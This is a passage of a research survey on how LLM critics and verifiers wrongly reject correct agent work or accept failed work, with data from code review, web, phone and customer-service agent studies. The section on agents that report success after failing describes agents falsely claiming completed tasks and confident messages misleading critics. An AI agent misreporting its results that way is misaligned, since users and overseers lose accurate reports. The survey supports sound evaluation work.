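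The evidence of each error was also always visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether a confident account could distract a critic from an error that is hard to find, as errors in real runs often are. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier checked agents' completed runs on retail tasks. It rejected 16 of the 92 correct runs (17%) but caught only 83 of the 137 failed ones (61%).

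All 19 tasks were about restaurants, and the two critics that hardly changed came from the same developer. The results don't show whether their size, their training or something else made them steadier.

### Asking a code reviewer to explain and fix

The critic's own instructions can also cause false rejections. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. They took the programs from three benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired each correct program with a buggy one. The models couldn't run the code. With one prompt, they had to answer only yes or no. With another, they also had to explain their answer. With the longest, they had to give a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

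The table gives each critic's false rejection rate followed by its false acceptance rate, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Critic | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% / 6% | 59% / 2% | 74% / 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28% / 14% | 27% / 14% | 35% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% / 5% | 43% / 4% | 49% / 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% / 16% | 89% / 4% | 83% / 13% |
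| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 46% / 17% | 37% / 21% | 62% / 12% |
| Average | 42% / 12% | 51% / 9% | 61% / 8% |

Every critic rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest. An explanation alone almost doubled GPT-4o's false rejections but reduced Mistral's.

On average, the longest prompt prevented about 4 false acceptances per 100 buggy programs and added about 19 false rejections per 100 correct ones. The average rates give a fall in c from −0.50 to −0.84, which means the critics became stricter. They also give a fall in d′ from 1.40 to 1.14, so the critics may have become worse at telling correct code from buggy code, but this d′ is only a rough guide because the rates are averaged over different models.

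Asking for an explanation as well as a verdict led to worse verdicts. The explanation couldn't have improved the verdict, because the prompt asked for the verdict first and a model such as GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers. But the request for an explanation was already in the prompt, so it could still influence the verdict. Jin and Chen suspect that a request for a fix biases the model toward judging that something needs fixing.

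### Invented objections

Jin and Chen also sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by the main objection. Four kinds made up 87% of them:

| Objection to correct code | Share |
|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example of an input that fails | 48% |
| The code breaks a rule that the requirement doesn't contain | 14% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, for example by using < where it needs ≤ | 13% |
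| The code fails a requirement that the critic has misread | 12% |

The same four complaints were the most common for all five models. Complaints about style or speed were rare, unlike o3's objections to formatting in CVE-Genie. The longest prompt told critics to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, which may have helped keep such complaints rare.

A critic can also reject a correct solution because it is unusual. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small critics, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, sometimes rejected correct answers to competition maths problems because the notation or derivation was uncommon.

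### Correct objections that count as errors

Some false rejections are labeling errors. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated Jin and Chen's study in November 2026 with GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. The measured false rejection rates depended heavily on how carefully Farrag checked the "correct" programs.

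| Critics and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| The same, after a further search for faulty programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs. The longer prompt raised false rejections in every row, by 19 points in the original study but only about 2 points in the last row. Newer models probably explain much of the drop between the first two rows, although Farrag also changed some settings.

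Wrong labels explain much of the rest. Even after the check with stronger tests, 79 programs labelled correct were faulty. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. In a systematic check of rejected programs, Farrag confirmed 39 new faults, 29 of which a critic had already described. The figures in the last row are probably a little too low, because Farrag looked mainly at rejected programs, so most faulty programs that every critic accepted are still labelled correct.

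*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a similar problem with planted errors. Human reviewers checked 25 cases in which a critic had objected to an answer that didn't contain the planted error, and they found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the critic had found a different, real error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. A team should therefore read a sample of the apparent false rejections before trying to make a critic more lenient, because otherwise it may train the critic to ignore real errors.

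More capable models rejected fewer correct programs in Farrag's tests. With the longest prompt and the labels from the third row, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate by 1.9 percentage points for Opus and 7.8 for Haiku.

The longer prompt also produces useful fixes. When the six critics correctly rejected a buggy program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. The false acceptance rate barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%, so a pipeline that uses only the verdict gains almost nothing by asking for a fix, but one that passes the feedback to the agent may gain a lot. To get the advantages of both prompts, Farrag suggests asking for the verdict alone and requesting an explanation in a separate call after a rejection, but hasn't tested this.

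### Running the critic's proposed fix

If a critic rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, software can run both and compare them. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this. It runs the two programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o, and then applies these rules:

- If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, so the filter accepts the original.
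- If the original passes and the fix fails, the filter also accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the critic judges the program again with the failed tests in view, up to twice. The rejection stands if this doesn't settle the matter.

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. False acceptances usually rose slightly, by up to 2.5 points.

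These results are partly due to the filter using the benchmark's own tests, which a correct program should pass by definition. A real pipeline may not have such good tests, and a team that had them would have less need for a critic. Farrag also found that the released code defined the MBPP tests but never called them, so any program that loaded without an error passed.

Farrag's version of the filter, with working tests and the newer critics, overturned 62 of 195 false rejections (32%). The false rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, while the false acceptance rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter worked just as well when it used only the examples printed in the requirement, so it doesn't need hidden tests. Many of the rejections it kept were justified. When Farrag excluded programs that later proved faulty, the filter overturned 30 of the remaining 58.

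An agent that follows a critic's advice may also break correct code. Of the fixes that critics proposed for programs labelled correct, 17.5% failed the tests or didn't run.

Many tasks have no ready-made checks, so a team might ask a model to write them. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports that between 88% and 96% of the false rejections by model-written checks came from checks that rejected every case for their task, correct or not. A team can catch these by trying each new check on at least one run known to be correct.

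### Labelling and completing the evidence

Labels that link evidence to its subject have the clearest experimental support, from Chen and colleagues' test. In an execution log, this would mean keeping each command next to its output and marking which file, environment or attempt the output belongs to. Researchers have not yet tested whether this helps as much with real logs.

Critics can also reject correct work because the labels they are given are wrong. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), critics checked answers that cited contract or legal clauses against a record of which clauses were still current. When the record wrongly marked a current clause as replaced, Qwen2.5 14B objected to all nine correct answers that cited it, compared with six when it had no record. A Gemma model objected to eight with the wrong record and four without one. Nine answers are too few to establish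 the size of the effect.

Missing evidence can cause more false rejections than missing labels. In Ghafouri's medical tests, critics rejected far fewer correct runs once they could see the record system's responses. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found the same with news summaries. A critic flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it saw only the summary, but 31% when it also had the original article.

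Adding a correct example summary next to the article raised the rate again, to 70%. A good summary can include facts that another good summary leaves out, and the critic seems to have treated such facts as unsupported. The same could happen if a critic compares an agent's patch with a reference patch, since there are often several ways to fix a bug. A reference answer improved the critic's judgments on questions with only one right answer.

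### Shortening the agent's narrative

Chen and colleagues recommend removing or summarising the agent's account before the critic sees it. In their tests with labelled evidence, Qwen3-Next rejected 25% of correct recommendations when there was no account and 65% with the fullest one. They didn't test automatic summaries, or their other suggestion of having one model check the account and another judge the work.

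In a real log, a team could remove the agent's claims about its own diligence and keep the commands, their results and the final answer. Removing more could hide faults. In trajectory-judge, for example, one type of fault was an invented promise in the agent's reply, which a critic can't catch if the reply is missing. To find out whether the shorter log helps, a team has to measure both error rates on the same runs, with and without the agent's claims about its diligence.

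### Requiring a quoted line or a failing input

A critic could be required to quote the line that shows the failure before it can reject a run. Simply asking for this is not enough. Jin and Chen's longest prompt included an instruction to refer to particular lines, conditions or behaviours, yet produced the most false rejections.

Kumar and colleagues got slightly better results with a stricter version, in which they numbered the sentences of the source text and required critics to cite one for each fault. False objections fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, while the share of real errors found fell by only half a percentage point. When a critic judges a log, a program could check that the line it quotes exists, but the critic could still misread that line.

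A failing input is better evidence than a quoted line, because software can check it by running the code. Jin and Chen propose asking the critic for a failing input and the part of the requirement that the code breaks, but they didn't test this. Software should then run the agent's original code on that input. Critics with tools don't always do this themselves. Farrag let a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra run Python while reviewing 300 programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version of the program. It rejected 18% of the correct programs. Even when software runs the original code, the critic may be wrong about what the output should be.

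Farrag also gave critics the results of running the examples in the requirement. This cut false rejections by 1.5 points when measured against the labels from the third row of the table above. Measured against the most carefully checked labels, the reduction was 0.4 points and could have been due to chance.

### Stating what counts as a fault

Another possible remedy is to tell the critic not to reject work for its style, its speed or breaking rules that the task doesn't contain. Jin and Chen included an instruction to ignore indentation and type hints but didn't compare results with and without it. Chen and colleagues suggest prompts that adjust a critic's strictness but leave them for future work.

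The evidence is better for the opposite approach of stating what does count as a fault. When Kumar and colleagues added explicit requirements to the prompt, false objections fell by about 3.6 per correct answer, more than with any other change in that test. A long list can backfire, however, because each item gives the critic one more thing to object to. On a different benchmark, a list of 25 fault types raised the false alarm rate by 19 points but raised the share of real errors found by only 8 points.

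A critic can also draw up the requirements itself. Jin and Chen tried two such prompts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). One told the critic to list the code's obligations and then check each of them. The other told it to describe what the code should do, describe what it does and compare the two. On average across the three benchmarks, the critics accepted 66% of correct code with a verdict-only prompt, 71% with the list and 77% with the comparison. But Jin and Chen tested only correct code. A critic that had become more lenient would show the same improvement, so the prompts also need testing on failed work.

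### Allowing "cannot tell"

Giving critics a third verdict, "cannot tell", is meant to stop them from treating "not proven" as "wrong". None of these studies tested it on agents' logs, and results from fact-checking suggest that critics don't use such an option reliably. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models the options "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, the models still chose "supported" or "refuted" 21% to 48% of the time, although the prompt told them not to and included three examples. They did about as badly when there was too little evidence. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, two of the models recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Asking about the evidence before asking for a verdict might therefore work better than adding an option, but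 Xu didn't test whether it does.

A team also has to decide what happens when the critic answers "cannot tell". If the pipeline sends the run back to the agent, the verdict has the same effect as a rejection, and the team should count it as one. If a person reviews the run, the team should report the share of correct runs and the share of failed runs sent to review, since a critic could otherwise look accurate by answering "cannot tell" on every hard case.

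The team should store the critic's original verdict separately from any changes the software makes to it. The fact-checking system studied in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) wrongly labeled 33 claims "not enough information". The critic had returned that verdict for only 15 of them. For the other 18, it had returned a definite verdict that a rule in the software then overrode, so a new prompt or a better model would not have fixed them.

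None of these remedies guarantees a particular false rejection rate. For critics that score each step of a run, *E-valuator* (2025) offers a statistical method that limits how often the system flags a successful run. A team could use it to cap false rejections at 5%, for example, but would still have to measure how many failed runs the critic then accepts.

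## Why critics accept failed work

An early test of an LLM critic found far more false acceptances than false rejections. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld puzzles, in which the solver plans how to move blocks one at a time into the required stacks. GPT-4 wrote and checked each plan, and if it rejected one, it wrote another, up to 15 times. The researchers then checked the final plans with VAL, a conventional program that verifies plans exactly. GPT-4 had accepted 54 of the 55 valid plans, a TPR of 98%, and 38 of the 45 invalid ones, an FPR of 84%.

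The design of the test inflates that FPR. The loop stopped as soon as the critic accepted a plan, so the final plans include every false acceptance but few of the correct rejections. GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans and rejected about 256. If nearly all of the rejected plans were invalid, the FPR over all plans would be 13%. Still, 38 of the 92 accepted plans (41%) were invalid. With VAL as the critic, the system solved 88 puzzles instead of 55.

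### Fourteen models judging feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore found similar leniency in 14 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each then judged whether the feedback was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. The critics judged written comments on code, not agent logs.

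Most critics had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%, so they accepted more than three quarters of the invalid feedback. Their accuracy didn't reflect this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, with a TNR of 53.5%, but it also had the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Its d′ of 1.07 and c of 0.45 suggest that it was stricter but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. A critic with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% has almost the same d′, 1.08, but a c of 1.21.

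Voting helped little. A majority vote of the 14 critics caught 19% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject, the panel caught 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The remaining 69% of the invalid feedback drew objections from three critics or fewer.

### Agents that report success after failing

False success occurs when an agent reports that it completed a task but the environment shows that the task failed. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied such runs in two benchmarks.

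The first, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check of the final state. Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed" and found that the agent had claimed success in 616 (36%). Human labels matched the search results in 91.5% of a sample of 200. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. By domain, the share was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop, but 3% for the telecom company, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Advani suggests that this independent check discourages false claims, but with only one such domain, other differences could explain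 the gap.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, tests coding agents on personal apps for email, payments and shopping. The agents end by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so the label doesn't depend on their wording. Agents using older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 recorded success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (76%). These figures exclude agent designs that always record success and runs that recorded nothing.

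Advani then gave five critics about 300 of the τ²-bench runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task in each one. The table shows the AUROC for telling false successes from real ones.

| Critic | Full log | Log without the closing message | Full log and task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
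| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | Not tested |

Three other prompts scored between 0.46 and 0.61. One told the critic to work through a checklist, another told it to go through the log turn by turn, and the third removed all of the agent's messages. No combination scored above 0.65. Giving the critic the task specification barely helped, even though it listed the expected actions, which even the agent hadn't seen.

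### Confident messages and missing evidence

Advani attributes these results to the agents' confident closing messages. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 gave runs a failure score from 0 to 1. Their scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended with a claim of success than for runs that ended with an admission of failure. That gap alone doesn't prove that the models were wrong, since an admission is good evidence that a run failed.

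In a more convincing test, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages of 45 runs in which the agent had failed and said so, making them claim success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as critics, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs (24%) because of the new message.

Removing these messages helped much less than it should have if they were the main problem. The critics may also have lacked the evidence they needed. Advani's text version of the logs cut every tool result to 300 characters, which could easily remove the line showing whether a change had gone through.

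*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports the opposite error, which supports this second explanation. Its critic labeled 97% of runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, as failures, including all 64 successful ones, and its AUROC was 0.48. Success in τ-bench depends on the final database, and a successful run can end with the same polite message as a failed one. This critic lacked the deciding evidence, as did the critic in trajectory-judge that was given only the request and reply.

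For AppWorld, Advani proposes that critics treat a long series of actions as a sign of completion, but the evidence for this is weaker. The critics saw only the names of the agent's calls to the apps, and no test varied the number of calls while keeping everything else the same. Advani also compared false successes with honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect critic would reject them all and get an AUROC of 0.5. The best result, 0.54, therefore doesn't show whether critics can recognise failed work in AppWorld.

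### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained a much simpler detector on labelled τ²-bench runs. It counts words and word pairs and uses decision trees to learn which ones predict false success. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It takes about a millisecond per log, compared with four seconds for an LLM critic. With 10% of runs flagged for human review, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best critic found 13%. Their precision was similar, at 50% for the detector and 58% for the critic.

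These figures can't be compared directly, because they come from different mixes of runs. The share of false successes in a mix equals the flag rate times the precision, divided by the share of false successes found, which gives 7% for the classifier and about 45% for the critic. The critic flagged only 10% of runs, so it could have found at most 22% of the false successes, and the 13% it found is less bad than it looks. Its 58% precision overstates its skill, because random flags would be right 45% of the time.

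If the scores follow normal distributions, a critic with an AUROC of 0.64 would find about 20% of the false successes in the classifier's mix of runs, and only about 14% of the runs it flagged would be false successes. The classifier's 72% detection rate may be too high for new tasks. That rate fits an AUROC of 0.94, which the classifier reached when runs of the same tasks appeared in both its training and test data. Under the same assumption, an AUROC of 0.83 corresponds to finding about 46%. Even at 46%, the classifier beats the critics by a wide margin, although they had no labelled runs to learn from.

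The classifier transferred poorly between domains. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. A simpler version's AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.83 with 100 labelled runs of each kind from the new domain. A team could use such a classifier to choose logs for people to review, but would need labelled runs from its own domain. An agent that phrased its false claims differently could also get past the classifier.

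### An ordering agent in production

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured how many defects got past the automated checks on a deployed agent. The agent takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. It searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms. In the test conversations, a program simulated the customer for five to nine turns, so they were not a sample of real traffic.

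People who read the first batch of transcripts found nine recurring problems, of which the automated checks had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate that decides whether a conversation passes had flagged none of them. The title refers to a rough average across batches, in which the checks caught about 18% of the problems.

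The checks did best on defects visible in a single reply and worst on those that required comparing several turns:

| Defect | What shows it | How often the checks caught it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language | One reply | Sometimes |
| A wrong price or total | A reply and the cart | Rarely |
| An item the agent wrongly says it added | Several turns | Rarely |
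| An order placed without a clear confirmation, or a confirmation the agent ignores | Several turns | Very rarely |
| "Confirm my order" applied to the wrong proposal | The whole conversation | Almost never |

In one conversation, a customer with dairy in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm the order anyway. The critic could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it had no suitable category for a safety problem.

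The software around the critic caused most of the misses. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the critic's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the critic wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described problems with the cart or the confirmation step. The critic scored 113 of those 114 under brand voice. None of the notes made the gate fail a conversation.

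Zhang and colleagues conclude that the critic often noticed the defects, and they propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. But nobody checked whether the critic's notes were correct. When two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in nine (11%). The critic wrote notes on 57% of the conversations in another set. If the two sets are comparable, at least two thirds of its notes were on conversations these readers would have found nothing wrong with. Connecting the notes to the gate could therefore replace many false acceptances with false rejections.

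### Frontier models as critics in 2026

Most of the critics in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as critics in July 2026 on 1,019 runs of agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each critic read the agent's reasoning and actions at every step and saw the last five screenshots. Its hard set contains 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on, and 70% of the 284 are failures.

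| Critic | TPR, all runs | FPR, all runs | TPR, hard set | FPR, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 11% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 12% | 66% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 14% | 62% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 20% | 91% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 13% | 48% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 31% | 91% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 54% | 99% | 99% |

The best critics were much less lenient than GPT-4o, but they still accepted about one failed run in nine, and almost a third of the failures in the hard set. Across all 27 critics, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one. Every critic's most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task. Newer models have since replaced those at the top of the table and may accept failed runs less often.

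Some of the leniency comes from a low threshold for accepting runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted nearly twice as many failed runs as Opus 4.8, but it distinguished successful runs from failed ones at least as well (its d′ over all runs was 2.8, against 2.6 for Opus). If Sonnet gave scores, a stricter cut-off might make it as good a filter as Opus.

The researchers also changed what the critics could see. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions reduced accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 23% of the verdicts. Removing only the reasoning reduced accuracy by 1.8 points. Varying which screenshots the critics saw shifted accuracy by less than half a point. Sun and colleagues infer that critics rely on the agent's account, which makes them easy to mislead. That is plausible, but deleting the agent's account would be a poor remedy for false acceptances, because the critics were less accurate without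 it.

### Searching the whole recording

A critic that sees only the last few screenshots can miss a mistake made earlier. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* introduces Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which searches every screenshot. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then scores each screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the verifier relies on the screenshot. It also checks separately for side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

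The table compares it with two older critics for web agents, each with its original model and with GPT-5.2. The runs came from a small agent, Fara-7B.

| Critic | TPR, 140 internal runs | FPR, 140 internal runs | TPR, 106 external runs | FPR, 106 external runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 76% | 45% | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% | 82% | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 67% | 22% | 88% | 40% |
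| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% | 71% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

With the newer model, both older critics accepted less failed work, but also less correct work. WebJudge's J fell on both sets. The Universal Verifier had the highest J on both sets, although it rejected almost a third of the correct runs. Its developers tuned it on the internal runs, so its FPR of 8% on the external runs is the better estimate.

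The external annotators also missed failures. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 17% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. Some of the verifier's apparent false rejections may therefore be labelling errors.

### Inspecting the final state

A critic can't find the deciding evidence if the recording doesn't contain it. For example, a screenshot can show edited text without showing whether the agent saved the file. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an ordinary LLM critic as scoring a "fixed packet" of information, unable to look for what is missing. The alternative is to give the critic tools to look for it.

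*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic that can read files, databases and settings on the computer or phone after the agent has finished, but can't change them. The critic may use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a requirement is met. It accepts the work only if it finds evidence for every essential requirement, and rejects it only if two separate checks show that a requirement is unmet. Otherwise it gives no verdict.

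The researchers compared it with a critic that saw the task and the final screenshot, and with a script that a model wrote to check each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR. "No verdict" counts as a rejection.

| Environment | Final screenshot | Model-written script | VeriCUA | VeriCUA gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 70% / 15% | 85% / 17% | 88% / 8% | 18% |
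| OSWorld (desktop) | 75% / 28% | 78% / 26% | 71% / 14% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 60% / 25% | 73% / 22% | 60% / 5% | 30% |

VeriCUA had the lowest false positive rate in every environment and rejected about 80% of the agents' false claims of success. In one AndroidWorld run, the agent was asked to record one video but recorded three clips and reported success. The other two methods accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

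The low false positive rate comes partly from the cautious rules for accepting work. On AndroidWorld, a version of VeriCUA that could see only the screen had the same number of false acceptances, 3 of 41, but accepted only 58% of the correct runs. Access to files and databases raised this to 88%, because the critic could decide cases it would otherwise have left undecided.

Labeling errors in OSWorld inflate VeriCUA's false positive rate (FPR). About 18 of its 28 false acceptances on the benchmark were runs that the official script had wrongly marked as failures. If these runs are counted as successes, the FPR falls from 14% to about 5%.

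Extra searching helped VeriCUA much less when it could examine only the OSReward recordings and not the machine. Its balanced accuracy was 86.3%, lower than the 88.2% from a single call to the same model. On the hard set it scored 68.3%, compared with 65.2% for the single call. This small gain took more than 300,000 tokens of text and images per run.

*AJ-Bench* tested the same models as critics with and without tools. It recreated the final state of each run by replaying the agent's actions, so the critic could inspect files, databases or office documents. For information-search tasks, the critic could search the web. Tools raised the F1 of GPT-5 mini from 59 to 72 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77. GPT-5 mini gained 18 to 31 points on office documents but only 2 on databases. F1 doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false acceptances. Allowing more inspection steps also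 helped, but more reasoning effort didn't reliably help.

### Letting code settle exact questions

Once a pipeline has access to the final state, a program can answer some questions exactly, without an LLM. It can check whether a refund exists, whether its amount is right and how many files an agent opened, and a confident message can't influence the results.

Several systems from 2026 divide the work in this way:

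- *Fara-1.5* (2026) compares the database before and after a run, row by row. An LLM then judges whether the changes match what the task required and nothing else.
- *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) rebuilds the shopping cart by reapplying the successful tool results in order. An LLM judges only questions that the record can't settle, such as the quality of the agent's replies.
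- *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses code to find out which files reached the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 receives that list and the agent's final report, and decides whether the report admits that the agent left some files unread.
- *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* has a program compare exact claims, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the cited source.

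The critic of the coffee-ordering agent lacked evidence such as the rebuilt cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving their critic the cart before and after each turn, along with the open proposal and any declared allergies, but they haven't tested this.

A pipeline also needs a rule for conflicting evidence. *Veritas* (2026), which generates verifiers for agent tasks, instructs them to reject a run if the final state is wrong, whatever the agent said or did. The verifiers use the log mainly for requirements that the final state can't show, and they need it to catch violations that leave no trace there, such as the forbidden approvals in NFTBench.

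## How the rates change with the task, the agent and the critic

A critic that works well for one agent can do much worse on another agent's work or on harder tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured these effects with GPT-4o and 14 open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions in 12 benchmarks 64 times, then acted as a critic and judged a sample of answers from all 15 models. The benchmarks contained 2,347 maths, 1,196 knowledge and 901 reasoning questions. The critics saw the question and the worked answer, but no reference answer.

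The researchers rated each question's difficulty by the share of all the models' attempts that got it right. In all three subjects, the critics' TPR rose as the questions got easier. Their TNR showed no clear trend.

### Why critics reject correct answers to hard questions

A critic often solves the question itself and rejects an answer that differs from its own. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The answer is 1/3, because Bob can return either of the two balls of the same colour among his six. GPT-4o, acting as the critic, counted only one suitable ball, arrived at 1/5 and rejected a correct answer.

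A simple model shows why this habit affects the TPR most. Suppose a critic answers a share s of the questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. Its TPR is then s. It accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its FPR is (1 − s)m, where m is the chance that its wrong answer matches the agent's wrong answer.

| Questions | s | m | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
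| Easy, with many possible answers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 1% |
| Hard, with many possible answers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30% | 7% |
| Too hard for the critic, with three options | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, the critic does worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues saw this on the hardest reasoning questions, some of which had only three options.

Solving mistakes don't explain every false rejection. GPT-4.1-mini looked for such mistakes in GPT-4o's explanations and found one in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard questions.

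### Stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to see

When Qwen2.5-72B judged maths answers, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B (a TNR of 0.68) but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Its TPR rose only slightly with the solver's strength. The comparison used only questions that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the strong models' failures didn't come from a harder set of questions.

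In one question, two people each pick one of the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly and then contradicted itself by counting an odd sum as even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but its reasoning was otherwise consistent and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, although it had solved the same question when it judged Llama's attempt.

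GPT-4.1-mini also searched the wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing conclusions, and found fewer in those from stronger models. The TNR still fell as solvers got stronger when the researchers used the larger Qwen3-235B as the critic, told the critic to solve the question first, or used two Qwen3 models that reason at length as critics. Unlike the other critics, the reasoning models also had a higher TNR on easier questions.

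### When a better problem-solver is a better critic

Solving ability predicted judging ability best at medium difficulty, where its correlation with balanced accuracy was above 0.9. These are approximate results for maths:

| Share of all attempts that were correct | How the critics compared |
|---|---|
| 20% to 30% (hard) | Qwen3-32B solved 60% and Qwen2.5-72B 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 |
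| 40% to 50% (medium) | Qwen3-32B solved 80% and had a balanced accuracy of 0.75, against 0.70 for a model that solved 50% |
| 90% to 100% (very easy) | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by 0.1 |

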